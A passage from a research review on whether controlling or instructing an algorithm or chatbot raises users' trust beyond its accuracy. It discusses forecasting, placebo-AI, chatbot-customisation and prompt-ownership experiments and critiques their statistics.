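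Study 2 tested how much freedom was necessary. In the same task, 816 people online could adjust the model's estimates by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, or not at all. The model was chosen by 71%, 71% and 68% of the three adjustment groups, which did not differ significantly, and by 47% of those who could make no adjustment. A limit of 2 percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5, and people given that limit adjusted by only 1.33 percentiles on average. People wanted some control, but within this range they hardly cared how much. Dietvorst and colleagues note that a limit of 1 or 20 percentiles might have produced a different result.

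People also preferred estimates they could adjust when the estimates came from another person. In a further experiment, the researchers offered some people an earlier participant's estimates instead of the model's. Letting people adjust the estimates by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who accepted the other person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who accepted the model's from 46% to 69%.

The claim about instructions depends on whether people who could adjust the model also believed it was more accurate. In Studies 1 and 2, participants rated their confidence in the model and estimated its average error after forecasting. Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences on either measure between people who could adjust the model and people who couldn't. Reliance rose by 21 to 44 percentage points with no comparable change in belief. Participants may have thought the model equally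 good in either case but disliked committing to estimates they couldn't correct.

Study 3 had 818 participants and two rounds of forecasts. In the first round, the researchers assigned people to use the model unaltered, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust it freely. People who could adjust it were clearly more satisfied with the method but only slightly more confident in it, and the difference in confidence was not statistically significant.

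A larger difference appeared when people chose a method for the second round. 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unaltered, compared with 12% of those who had not. At the end, the first group also rated the model's accuracy relative to their own more highly than the second group did.

This comparison comes closest, among these experiments, to showing that control raises trust in a system, because the model was the same for everyone. But as Dietvorst and colleagues mention, people who used the unaltered model made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they didn't learn how well they would have done. The others had tried to improve on the model and then seen the results. Their higher opinion of the model, compared with themselves, may come from what they learned about their own forecasting rather than from a feeling of control.

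### Replications with other forecasts

Other researchers have found the same preference with different tasks. In *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), 157 students in Germany forecast the price of an invented share. In the preregistered study *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025), 280 people forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. The table shows how many people chose the algorithm.

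| Experiment | Without adjustment | Limit on adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 32% | 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 47% | 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | | 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | | 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | 44% | €5, for a share worth about €100 | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 50 bicycles, with average demand at 190 | 74% |

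Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of their participants graphs of how the model used each piece of information, but this made little difference to their choices. Among participants who had to choose, 64% of those who saw the graphs took the model, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference well within chance. Letting people change the forecasts had more effect than explaining them, although participants saw the graphs only once and may not have studied them.

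Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, repeated the earlier work with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Their results only partly confirmed it, and they warn of problems with reproducibility.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a much smaller effect among 292 people. Participants chose between the recommendations of an algorithm and those of an equally accurate person. They preferred the algorithm 66% of the time, and the chance to adjust its recommendations raised this preference by 7 percentage points. The increase may have been smaller because participants who turned down the algorithm had to accept a stranger's judgement, whereas those in the other experiments could use their own.

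### When more reliance is an improvement

Participants in these experiments generally did better when they relied more on the algorithm, because it was more accurate than they were. In the second round of Study 3, people who used their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unaltered were off by 18.2. Suppose everyone's error matched one of these figures. If 32% of people chose the model, as in Study 1 without adjustment, the average error would be

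0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5 = 22.5

If 76% chose the model, the average error would fall to 19.7. If the model were instead worse than the participants, with an average error of 30, the same increase in reliance would raise the average error from 26.3 to 28.7. The percentage of people who choose a system therefore isn't enough to tell whether they trust it too much, because that also depends on how accurate the system is and what they would use instead.

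The visa user's alternative is the embassy's website, which is probably more accurate than the chatbot. If writing an instruction leads her to stop checking the website, relying on the chatbot more makes her worse off. Someone whose alternative is a half-remembered conversation with a friend could benefit from the same increase in reliance. Reliance can be a problem even without trust inflation. The visa user could know that the chatbot is right 80% of the time and still stop checking, because having written an instruction makes her more comfortable with the remaining errors.

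Participants in the forecasting experiments also knew the model's average error, which chatbot users don't. Dietvorst and colleagues told them before they chose, as did Bohlen and colleagues. This left less room for control to change people's beliefs about accuracy, which may explain why confidence moved so little in Studies 1 and 2. If so, beliefs could change more when nobody states an error rate. An experiment with chatbots could test this by telling only half of the participants how often the model is wrong.

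Adjustments can help or harm. In the bicycle task, 68 of the 280 participants were more accurate than the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its forecasts, so some people corrected its mistakes. In the second round of Study 3, people who could adjust without limit were off by 20.3 percentiles, which was worse than the unaltered model. Those with a limit of 10 did about as well as the model.

Sele and Chugunova found that letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made decisions less accurate overall, even though more people accepted the algorithm. Participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were worst. A control is little help in catching errors that people can't spot. Sele and Chugunova expect the trade-off between wider use and lower accuracy to depend on how reliable the system is, how much the person overseeing it knows, and whether that person can understand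 the information behind its recommendations.

### Control before and after the answer

Someone who writes an instruction acts before the answer exists, while someone who adjusts a forecast has already seen it and has the final say over the result. The nearest equivalent to writing an instruction in the forecasting experiments is a third group in the study by Gubaydullina and colleagues. This group could not change the forecasts but could decide in advance how much weight the algorithm gave to investor mood, one of its four inputs. In this group, 58% chose the algorithm, compared with 44% of those who had no influence and 69% of those who could adjust the result.

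The researchers conclude that people want the last word and that influence over the input is not enough, but their sample is too small to establish this. With about 52 people in each group, the difference between 58% and 44% is compatible with a true effect anywhere from a decrease of 5 percentage points to an increase of 33. The difference between 69% and 58% could also easily be due to chance. Participants also knew that the input they could influence was the weakest of the four, which may have made the offer less attractive.

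Cheng and Chouldechova also compared the two kinds of control. Letting people choose which type of algorithm to train made them more willing to use it, but letting them change its inputs did not. People who had control over both the process and the result were no more willing than people who had only one. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, an earlier summary of this research, states that involving users does not always make them rely on a model more.

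Like a choice of algorithm, an accuracy instruction seems to determine what kind of system a chatbot user is dealing with, but like a change of inputs, it doesn't give her the final say over the answer. She has that anyway, because she can reject a reply, ask for another or edit the text herself. If having the final say is what makes people comfortable with an imperfect system, the instruction may add little to her reliance. To test this, researchers would have to compare people who can only write an instruction, people who can only edit the answers, and people who can do both.

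## Trust raised by description alone

Participants in the feed and forecasting experiments had a control to use, even if it did little. Other researchers have removed the control. They tell participants that an AI will help them with a task, when no such AI exists, and measure what changes. If hearing about a helpful system raises trust, some of the rise that follows an accuracy instruction would occur without the user writing anything, and writing the instruction would matter only if it raised trust further.

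### Expectancy effects

The most familiar expectancy effect is the placebo effect in medicine, where a patient takes a sugar pill, believes it is a painkiller and reports less pain. Researchers therefore compare a new drug with a placebo as well as with no treatment. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), Kosch, Welsch and colleagues argue that studies of software need a similar comparison, because people who try a new AI system and an old one can usually tell which is supposed to be better.

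Placebos change what people report more readily than what researchers can measure. Kosch and colleagues cite a review of 130 medical studies that supports this. They also cite an experiment in which people who thought they had taken Ritalin, a drug that improves focus, expected to perform better but did not perform any better. Trust inflation is similar in that belief rises more than accuracy does.

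*The placebo effect of human augmentation* (Villa, Kosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of expectation. A response expectancy is about one's own reactions ("this will make me faster"), and a stimulus expectancy is about how something outside oneself will seem. Response expectancies usually have the stronger effect, while the effect of a stimulus expectancy depends on how ambiguous the thing is. Most sham-AI experiments create response expectancies, because participants expect to do better themselves. The visa user expects better answers, which is closer to a stimulus expectancy, so the experiments may overstate the effect on her, although a date she can't check is certainly ambiguous.

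### Word puzzles with an imaginary AI

In the first of two online experiments by Kosch and colleagues, 255 people each unscrambled the same 20 English words, with 45 seconds per word. The researchers told 84 people that they would get no help. They told 93 that the puzzles would become easier after wrong answers and harder after right ones. They told the remaining 78 that an AI would read their pulse and emotions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them. In fact, everyone got the words in random order.

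People given the error-based story had higher expectations of their own performance than people without help, and they still rated it higher afterwards. The webcam story made no clear difference to expectations or later ratings. All three groups solved about the same share of the puzzles: 71% without help, 71% with the error-based story and 68% with the webcam story.

Participants in the error-based group could have noticed that a wrong answer didn't bring an easier word. They still believed, more strongly than the people without help, that the puzzles had adapted to their performance. Only the webcam group thought that the puzzles had adapted to their stress. Kosch and colleagues suggest that people gave more weight to the times an easy word happened to follow an error than to the times it didn't. Someone who has asked a chatbot for accuracy might similarly notice the answers that look carefully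 checked.

In the second experiment, each of 75 people attempted 40 puzzles without help and 40 with the supposed webcam AI. Before each set, they predicted how many they would solve. They predicted 24.4 with the AI and 21.1 without it (*d* = 0.32), but solved about 24 in both cases.

People who expected a larger benefit from the AI also tended to solve more puzzles with it, which Kosch and colleagues treat as partial evidence that expectations improve performance. Practice could produce the same correlation. If people expect to do better on their second set of puzzles, and do, their prediction and their score will both be higher for whichever condition came second.

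### An AI that supposedly does harm

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) tried to produce the opposite effect with a negative description. In their laboratory, 64 people saw one of two letters for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to show which it was. Each person did 200 trials with an AI supposedly switched on and 200 with it off. The researchers said that the AI adjusted the pace to the person's performance and stress, which electrodes on the hand appeared to measure. They told 31 people that the system had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users, and the other 33 that it was unreliable and had worsened performance and raised stress.

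Both groups expected the AI to help. Participants estimated that they would score 142 out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it (*d* = 0.53), averaged across estimates made before and after the task. Reading the positive rather than the negative description made no clear difference.

Performance improved too, but by much less. Participants averaged 604 milliseconds per response with the AI supposedly on and 611 with it off (*d* = 0.12), and they were 90.1% accurate compared with 89.4%. Practice affected speed more than the sham AI did, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Kloft and colleagues also fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until they have enough to answer. With the sham AI on, people gathered evidence faster and waited for slightly more of it, which would explain why they were both faster and more accurate.

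Belief in the AI may not have caused this improvement. When the researchers revealed the deception, 10 of the 64 participants said they had not believed in the AI and 27 said they had been partly suspicious. The gain in speed did not depend on what people said they had believed. Perhaps the doubters believed in the AI during the task and denied it later, or perhaps the word "active", which stayed on the screen, made everyone more alert.

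Some people may also have ignored the negative description because they barely read it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read the negative description and estimated how they would perform, but did not do the task. To continue, 46 of them had to answer questions about the text correctly, while the other 44 could continue whatever they answered. Those who could continue with wrong answers expected about 20 more correct responses with the AI than without it, while those who had to answer correctly expected about 3 more, which was not distinguishable from zero. The latter group still expected to be faster and do better overall with the AI. Asked to explain their estimates, participants wrote 64 comments that described AI as a helpful assistant and only 13 that expressed distrust.

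The formula for trust inflation applies to both experiments if the participant's own score replaces the accuracy of the answers.

| | Word puzzles, second experiment (Kosch and colleagues) | Letter task (Kloft and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Believed score without the sham AI | 52.6% | 64.9% |
| Believed score with it | 61.0% | 71.2% |
| Actual score without it | 60.8% | 89.4% |
| Actual score with it | 61.2% | 90.1% |
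| Inflation | about 8 points | about 6 points |

The sham AI did not make the average participant overconfident in either experiment. People underestimated themselves without it. When they had it, the puzzle solvers predicted their average score almost exactly, and people in the letter task still guessed 19 points too low.

### How long the belief lasts

A description matters more if people still believe it after using the system, as they did in the second word-puzzle experiment. Participants' ratings of their performance dropped by more than a point on a seven-point scale after they did the puzzles, but the drop was about the same with and without the AI, so the gap between the two remained.

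The belief weakened more in the letter task. On a scale from 0 (slower with the AI) to 100 (faster), participants averaged 62 beforehand and 55 afterwards. When asked directly whether the AI had improved their performance, participants in both groups gave answers that averaged close to neutral.

Description alone also had little lasting effect in a test of an ordinary computer mouse. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets under three conditions. In one, they knew the mouse was ordinary. In another, they believed machine learning was correcting their movements, and in the third, that an AI was steering the cursor with the help of body sensors. The students expected to do better in both sham conditions, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of the task's demands and the mouse's usability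 showed no difference. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but probably not an improvement as small as the one in the letter task.

Some of the disagreement may come from the questions the studies asked. Kosch and colleagues, Kloft and colleagues, and von Felten and colleagues all used the same workload questionnaire, and none found a difference on it. The lasting effects appeared when people compared their performance with and without the AI, or estimated their scores. A researcher who asks chatbot users whether their work felt easier could therefore miss a change in how accurate they think the answers are.

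Each of these experiments took place in a single session, so they can't show whether a belief would survive weeks of use, during which the visa user might find more errors.

### Taking risks and taking advice

Villa and colleagues tested whether a false belief in technology changes what people do. They fitted people with a cap of electrodes that supposedly read their brain waves and played inaudible sounds to sharpen their thinking. The 27 people in the analysis then played a card game. In each round they saw 27 cards face up, then the cards turned over and shuffled too fast to follow. Most cards won 10 or 30 points, but one or three lost 250 or 750. Players chose how many cards to turn over, and each extra card added risk. They played 20 rounds with the cap supposedly on and 20 with it off.

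Before playing, participants expected to score 480 points with the cap on and 347 with it off. But on average, the description did not clearly change how many cards they turned over. Only people who expected a larger gain from the cap took more risks when they thought it was on. The researchers could not assign expectations at random, so another trait, such as a readiness to accept what experimenters say, might explain both the high expectations and the extra risk.

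Villa and colleagues also report that players still believed in the cap after the game. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they compared the answers with 3 as the neutral value on a scale from 1 to 7, whose midpoint is 4. After the game, agreement that the cap had helped averaged 4.44, which is not clearly above the midpoint with only 27 people.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) studied advice from an app, which is closer to what a chatbot user receives. Its idea came from an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if the researcher said they were in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

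Eiband and colleagues had 30 people use a mock diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The last ten read how the app used the mother's details and how certain it was of its recommendation.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
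|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in stated trust between no explanation and an empty one is too large to plausibly be due to chance, even with groups this small. The difference in choices is less certain, because a split as uneven as 0 and 4 would occur about 9% of the time even if the explanations had no effect.

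One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised quality. It told users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This gives no real reason, but three people who rejected the salad mentioned the promise. The experiment may therefore show that an unsupported assurance raises trust, rather than that any sentence containing "because" does. This makes the experiment more relevant to accuracy instructions, which also concern quality.

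People can change their opinion of a system without changing how closely they follow its advice. Von Felten and colleagues cite work by Leffrang and Mueller, who labelled an ordinary statistical model as "AI". The label changed how people saw the model but not how much of its advice they took.

### A university's chatbot and ChatGPT

Descriptions of language models can also lower people's opinion of them. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026), 365 people chose between a powerful model and an energy-efficient one. Those who picked the efficient model were less satisfied and rated its quality lower, although both groups wrote similar prompts. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but because participants chose their own model, the groups may have differed from the start.

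The best evidence from everyday use is in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025), which reports a spring 2025 survey of 526 students and employees at a German university. The survey asked about ChatGPT and the university's own customised chatbot, both of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. The main comparison covers the 116 people who used both at least once a month and rated each on scales from 1 to 5.

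| Average rating | University chatbot | ChatGPT | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.60 | 3.08 | 0.73 |
| Perceived hallucinations (invented or false content) | 3.23 | 3.85 | −0.72 |
| Privacy concerns | 2.38 | 3.61 | −1.15 |
| Caution about hallucinations | 4.18 | 4.13 | 0.12 |
| Usefulness | 4.01 | 3.98 | 0.04 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. People reported being about equally cautious with both systems, for example in how often they checked answers against other sources. But the questions on caution did not form a very reliable scale, so the study may have missed a real difference.

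The university mostly changed what users saw. The chatbot had the university's logo and colours and displayed how much of the monthly allowance was left. It warned about false information only on the login page, while ChatGPT showed its warning below the text box in every conversation. The university also offered training sessions and information about the system.

Some changes went beyond description. The university set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, to zero and gave the model a fixed instruction to be a helpful assistant. The provider processed the data within the EU and did not use conversations for training, so users had some reason to worry less about privacy.

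To check whether the university chatbot really made fewer errors, Hannig and colleagues gave both systems 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The university chatbot answered 25 falsely and ChatGPT 19. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises false statements, the university chatbot did slightly better, scoring 71.9% to ChatGPT's 70.1% across 10,000 examples.

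Hannig and colleagues conclude that users may be trusting the university chatbot too much, since they noticed fewer hallucinations in it even though it perhaps produced more. The test was too small to establish that it produced more. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the results are compatible with the university chatbot being anywhere from 7 percentage points better to 31 points worse. TruthfulQA's questions are also chosen to mislead and are unlikely to resemble what students and staff usually ask. The results don't support the belief that the university chatbot was more accurate, but they don't rule it out.

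Even if the two systems were equally accurate, the survey could not show what caused the difference in trust. The logo, the missing warning, the privacy rules and the training sessions were all present at once, and nobody assigned users to one system or the other. People used the university chatbot mainly for work or study but used ChatGPT for private purposes too, so they may have asked the two systems different questions and encountered different errors. ChatGPT also had features that the university chatbot lacked, such as web search and file uploads. The questionnaire always asked about the university chatbot first.

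Two other results make it less clear that the logo made people trust the chatbot. If the university's reputation had raised trust in its chatbot, the trust gap should have been wider among people who trusted the university more. Those people trusted both the university chatbot and ChatGPT more, by similar amounts. Hannig and colleagues also compared 70 people who regularly used only the university chatbot with 217 who used only ChatGPT. The groups differed in perceived hallucinations but not significantly in trust. The trust gap may depend on people having both systems to compare, as the visa user can compare her chatbot before and after the instruction.

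### From descriptions to requests

The instruction "be accurate" differs from the description "this system is accurate" mainly in its grammar, and a person who has just written it will read the next answer with accuracy in mind. The word-puzzle experiment suggests that this person could then perceive accuracy in the answer, since participants perceived the kind of adaptation that the researchers had described to them.

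The main difference is where the words come from. Participants heard about the sham AI from researchers, who presumably knew what it did, and users of the university chatbot heard about it from the institution that ran it. The visa user wrote her sentence herself and knows that it is a request. One would therefore expect a request to raise trust less than an expert's description, unless the act of writing itself raises trust.

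The chatbot's reply can obscure this difference. If a user asks for accuracy and the chatbot answers that it will give only verified information, its reply is an assurance much like the one in the diet app. That assurance may raise her trust regardless of who wrote the instruction. Researchers could separate the effect of the assurance from the effect of writing the instruction by having the chatbot acknowledge the instruction for only half of the participants.

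The results of Kloft and colleagues suggest two reasons why an instruction might raise trust only a little, or even lower it. First, people expected an AI to help them almost regardless of what the researchers said about it. If chatbot users are similar, they have much of their trust before they write anything, and an instruction may not add much. Second, the people who had to show that they understood the negative description lowered their estimates. An instruction that reminds users of the model's mistakes, such as "say if you are unsure", may have a similar effect.

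An experiment on authorship therefore needs a group who neither write nor receive an instruction, but are told by the researchers that the chatbot is set up to be accurate. This group would show how much trust a description alone produces, and people who write the instruction themselves would have to trust the chatbot more than this group does. If authorship adds a *d* of 0.2, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, roughly five times as many as Kosch and colleagues analysed in their second experiment.

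## Experiments in which users shape a chatbot's output

Researchers in the sham-AI experiments told people what a system would do but gave them no say in it. Chatbot users can change the output by asking for a shorter answer, adjusting the chatbot's manner or writing a longer request. Several experiments have measured how people feel after shaping a chatbot's output in these ways. None tested a request for accuracy, and most measured feelings close to trust, such as control, ownership or rapport.

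### The user as source

The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar set out the main theory in this area, the agency model of customisation, in *Self as source* (2008). In a newspaper, the source of a story is a journalist or an editor. A reader who picks the topics and layout of her own news page does part of the editor's job. According to the model, she therefore sees herself as a source of what the page shows, and so views it more favourably. *Interactivity as self-expression*, a field experiment with 141 people, found that customising a web portal or blogging on it affected people's engagement, sense of agency and opinion of the site.

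Hyunjin Kang and Sundar tested whether customisation also makes people less critical. In their experiment, 146 people each built a page on a web portal, according to Penn State's *Trust issues*. Some designed the page as they liked, while others copied a design the researchers supplied. Everyone then received a message from either a doctor or a non-expert about the health effects of sunscreen or milk. *When self is the source*, the published account of the experiment, reports that people who had designed their own page tended to examine the message less systematically and were more willing to follow its advice. Kang and Sundar attribute this to identity, because these people felt more strongly that their page represented them.

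Choosing a page's layout gives users no reason to believe the page's claims about milk. If an accuracy instruction has a similar effect, the visa user would check less because the chatbot now feels like hers. But the portal's message was meant to persuade, and the researchers measured whether people would follow it, not how likely they thought it was to be true. The visa user also knows that she supplied only the request and that the date came from elsewhere.

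### Shorter and simpler answers from Gemini

*Shorter and Simpler* (2025), by Hui Min Lee, Peixin Hua, Rehab Alayoubi and Sundar, applied the agency model to a chatbot. It is the closest published experiment to the claim about accuracy instructions. The researchers recruited 194 people through a university participant pool and gave them four questions to ask Google's Gemini, each about a controversial health topic on which people might suspect misinformation. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group read the answers unchanged, another could use Gemini's options for changing an answer, such as making it shorter or longer, and the third had to use those options. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire.

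In *Unveiling the Nature of Generative AI Customization*, Lee, Hua and Alayoubi predicted that people who customised the answers would feel more in control, would therefore find Gemini more credible, and would therefore be less inclined to check facts. They also expected customisation to make people rely more on mental shortcuts, which would also raise credibility and reduce checking. They made no prediction about the overall effect on fact-checking.

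Only part of the prediction was correct. Customisation increased people's sense of control, and those who felt more in control were more satisfied with the answers and found Gemini more credible. But neither credibility nor the use of mental shortcuts affected intentions to check facts. People who felt more in control had stronger intentions to check, the opposite of what the team had expected.

Lee and colleagues conclude that control empowers people to verify what they read. This is plausible, since someone who has just made a chatbot redo its answer knows she need not accept the first version. More checking would also make a rise in trust less harmful. If writing an instruction led the visa user to check 60 of every 100 answers instead of 50, she would miss about 8 of the 20 errors in them instead of 10, even if she had become too confident in the chatbot.

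However, people who intend to check a chatbot's output may not always do so. The people interviewed for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* saw themselves as the final judges of what is true, but few of them checked a chatbot's sources every time. People's stated trust may also change without their behavior changing. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed a model's claims beside the supporting evidence. They trusted the model less than they did with an ordinary interface (*d* = 0.44), but how much they relied on it did not differ significantly.

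The topics may have mattered too. Lee and colleagues chose questions that would make people wary, and wary people who feel in control may use that control to check the answers. The visa user's questions are duller, and she had stopped thinking about errors by the time she stopped checking. The experiment can't show how a sense of control affects someone who isn't thinking about errors.

A participant who asked Gemini for a shorter answer could see that she got one, so she was right to feel some control. If she then found Gemini more credible, she was taking the fact that it followed her request about length as a sign that its health information was reliable. The visa user might make a similar inference from a careful tone, but she has less evidence that she controls the output. Gemini's options also change an answer the user has already seen, so using them is more like adjusting a forecast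 than writing an instruction in advance.

### What an indirect effect establishes

The finding that customisation raised credibility through a sense of control comes from mediation analysis. This method divides the effect of one thing on another into a part that passes through a third variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. Here the mediator is perceived control. Let X be 1 for people who customised and 0 for people who did not. Leaving out constants and random variation, the researcher estimates two equations:

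control = a × X

credibility = c′ × X + b × control

The number *a* is the difference in perceived control that customisation makes. The number *b* is the difference in credibility between two people in the same group whose perceived control differs by one point. The indirect effect is their product, *ab*. In an invented example, customisation adds 0.5 points of control and each point of control goes with 0.4 points of credibility, so the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 points. The total effect is c′ + ab, where c′ is the direct effect.

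A positive indirect effect is compatible with any total effect. If the direct effect (c′) is −0.20, it cancels out the indirect effect, and people who customise the chatbot find it no more credible than others do. If c′ is −0.30, they find it less credible. A negative direct effect is quite possible here, because Steyvers and colleagues found that people have more confidence in longer explanations. Participants who shortened Gemini's answers may have felt more in control while finding the answers less convincing. The total effect matters most for the claim about instructions, because it measures whether people end up trusting the chatbot more.

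The total effect is also hard to measure in a study of this size. With about 65 people in each group, a comparison between two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, so a smaller rise in credibility could easily go undetected.

Mediation analysis doesn't establish that control caused the credibility either. Lee and colleagues assigned people at random to customise or not, so customisation can explain a difference in control between the groups. They did not assign anyone to feel in control. Suppose that some people are enthusiastic about technology and that enthusiasm, E, raises both ratings, while control has no effect on credibility:

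control = 0.5 × X + E

credibility = 0.4 × E

Since E equals control − 0.5 × X, the second line can be rewritten as

credibility = 0.4 × control − 0.2 × X

The analysis would therefore give *b* = 0.4 and an indirect effect of 0.20, although neither customisation nor control had changed anyone's opinion of the chatbot. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for participants' use of generative AI, familiarity with it, attitude to it and trust in it. These adjustments can't account for everything that varies between sessions. For example, a participant who happened to get four good answers might feel more in control and find Gemini more credible for that reason alone.

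Participants' opinions of Gemini's answers could also have influenced how much control they felt they had. They answered all the questions after they had finished with Gemini, and someone impressed by an answer may decide that she steered the chatbot well, as the control heuristic predicts.

*Optimized but Unowned* (2026) compares goals that people wrote themselves with goals that an AI wrote for them. The AI's goals were better formed, but people felt less ownership of them. Ownership at the start predicted whether people had acted on their goals two weeks later, and the indirect effect through ownership was 0.41, or 32% of the total effect. Because ownership was measured first, later action can't have caused it, but a person's general drive could still have caused both.

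### Whether a text feels like one's own

Psychological ownership, the feeling that something is one's own whether or not one legally owns it, could be another reason for people to trust a chatbot they have instructed. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) tested how prompt length affects this feeling. Each of the 31 participants wrote four stories of 150 to 200 words, each about three given nouns. They wrote one story alone and three with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, using prompts of at least 3, 50 or 150 words. After each story, they rated their sense of ownership, their responsibility for the story, and their personal and emotional connection to it. The ownership score is the average of these four ratings.

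| What the person wrote | Ownership (1 to 7) | Similarity of that text to the story (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt of at least 3 words | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| Prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 0.43 |
| Prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 0.59 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | Identical |

Longer prompts increased people's sense of ownership of the story, but only up to a point. In a second experiment with 34 people, the ownership score was 4.69 when prompts had to be at least 150 words long, 4.70 at 175 words and 4.54 at 200. People whose prompt was as long as the story still felt much less ownership of it than of one they had written alone.

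Joshi and Vogel think that ownership rose partly because people recognised their own ideas in the result. Of the 62 prompts in the two longer conditions of the first experiment, 25 contained only plot, 33 mixed plot with instructions, and 4 contained only instructions. One participant noticed that with a longer prompt, ChatGPT produced a story almost the same as their own. Ownership in that experiment was also more closely related to the similarity between prompt and story than to the time people spent writing.

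An accuracy instruction contributes no content of this kind. "Be accurate and say if you are unsure" is only eight words long, and nothing in a paragraph about visa deadlines would remind the user that she wrote the instruction. If trust in a chatbot depended on ownership of its text, such an instruction should add little trust, unless effort matters more than Joshi and Vogel's results suggest. They also found a way to make users put in more effort. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), prompts grew from an average of 35 words to 77 when users had to hold down the submit button for up to 20 seconds unless they wrote more.

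Joshi and Vogel did not measure trust, which is different from ownership. A person can feel that a story is entirely hers and still think it is bad. A story about an apple, a doctor and a house also can't be factually wrong, as a deadline can. The ownership questions include responsibility, which might raise or lower trust. Someone who feels responsible for a letter has a reason to check its dates before sending it.

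*Generative Confidants* (2026) reports interviews about emotional support in which 21 participants described how they controlled their conversations with an AI. Most said they did not fully trust its replies and judged for themselves whether the replies were valid. Many also held the user mainly responsible if things went badly. This resembles the self-blame in the feed experiments, except that here people blamed the user for trusting the AI rather than for wording a request badly.

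### Trust during an essay

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) measured trust directly and repeatedly. They gave 302 native English speakers 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, with GPT-4.1 available in a panel beside the text. Before sending each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the model to support them in the task. They also rated their self-efficacy, here their confidence that they could complete the task alone.

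On average, trust rose by 0.111 points with each turn of the conversation, and self-efficacy fell by 0.115. Participants took 4.67 turns on average, so each change came to about half a point over a typical session. The fall in self-efficacy may matter as much as the rise in trust, because writers who are less confident in themselves also have more reason to leave the model's text alone.

Trust was stable for most participants (76.5%). Park and colleagues counted a person's trust as having increased if it ended at least 2 points higher than it began, which happened for 15.6% of participants. Trust decreased for 1.0%, and for the rest it moved by 2 points or more during the session and came back. The people whose trust increased had started at 4.00 on average, compared with 5.96 for the stable group. This difference is partly due to the scale's maximum of 7, because nobody who starts at 6 or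 7 can gain 2 points.

Participants wrote their own prompts, but the researchers did not vary what the prompts asked for, so the results can't show that writing prompts raised trust. Participants may have trusted the model because they found it helpful. The trust question was about support in a writing task, and a model can help with an essay and still invent a statistic. Participants asked the model to review or evaluate their work in only 105 of the 1,410 prompts, and this was the closest they came to telling it to push back. Review requests were more common among people whose self-efficacy fell and then recovered than among those whose self-efficacy fell and stayed down.

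Park and colleagues measured ownership separately, with a single question at the end about how much people felt they were the author of the text. They also asked whether people had felt in control of the writing. Both feelings were stronger among people whose self-efficacy had remained stable. These two questions are about the essay and its writer, while the trust question is about the model. Someone who used the model only to find a synonym could feel like the author of every sentence and have hardly any opinion of the model.

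The upward drift can distort comparisons of trust before and after an instruction. If trust rises by a tenth of a point per turn without any new instruction, a user who writes one after five turns and rates the chatbot again after ten would probably report more trust even if the instruction had no effect. Researchers can correct for this only by following a second group that keeps using the chatbot without an instruction.

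### A chatbot with eight sliders

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, did compare trust before and after people shaped a chatbot, but had no such second group. Their 60 participants set a chatbot's personality with eight sliders, labelled with traits such as "decency", "vibrancy" and "subservience". Each participant had three conversations, about a stressful week at work, a nightmare involving a giant talking sandwich, and a difficult team project. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could then change one after each turn. The settings affected the model because the software added a description of the chosen level of each trait to every message.

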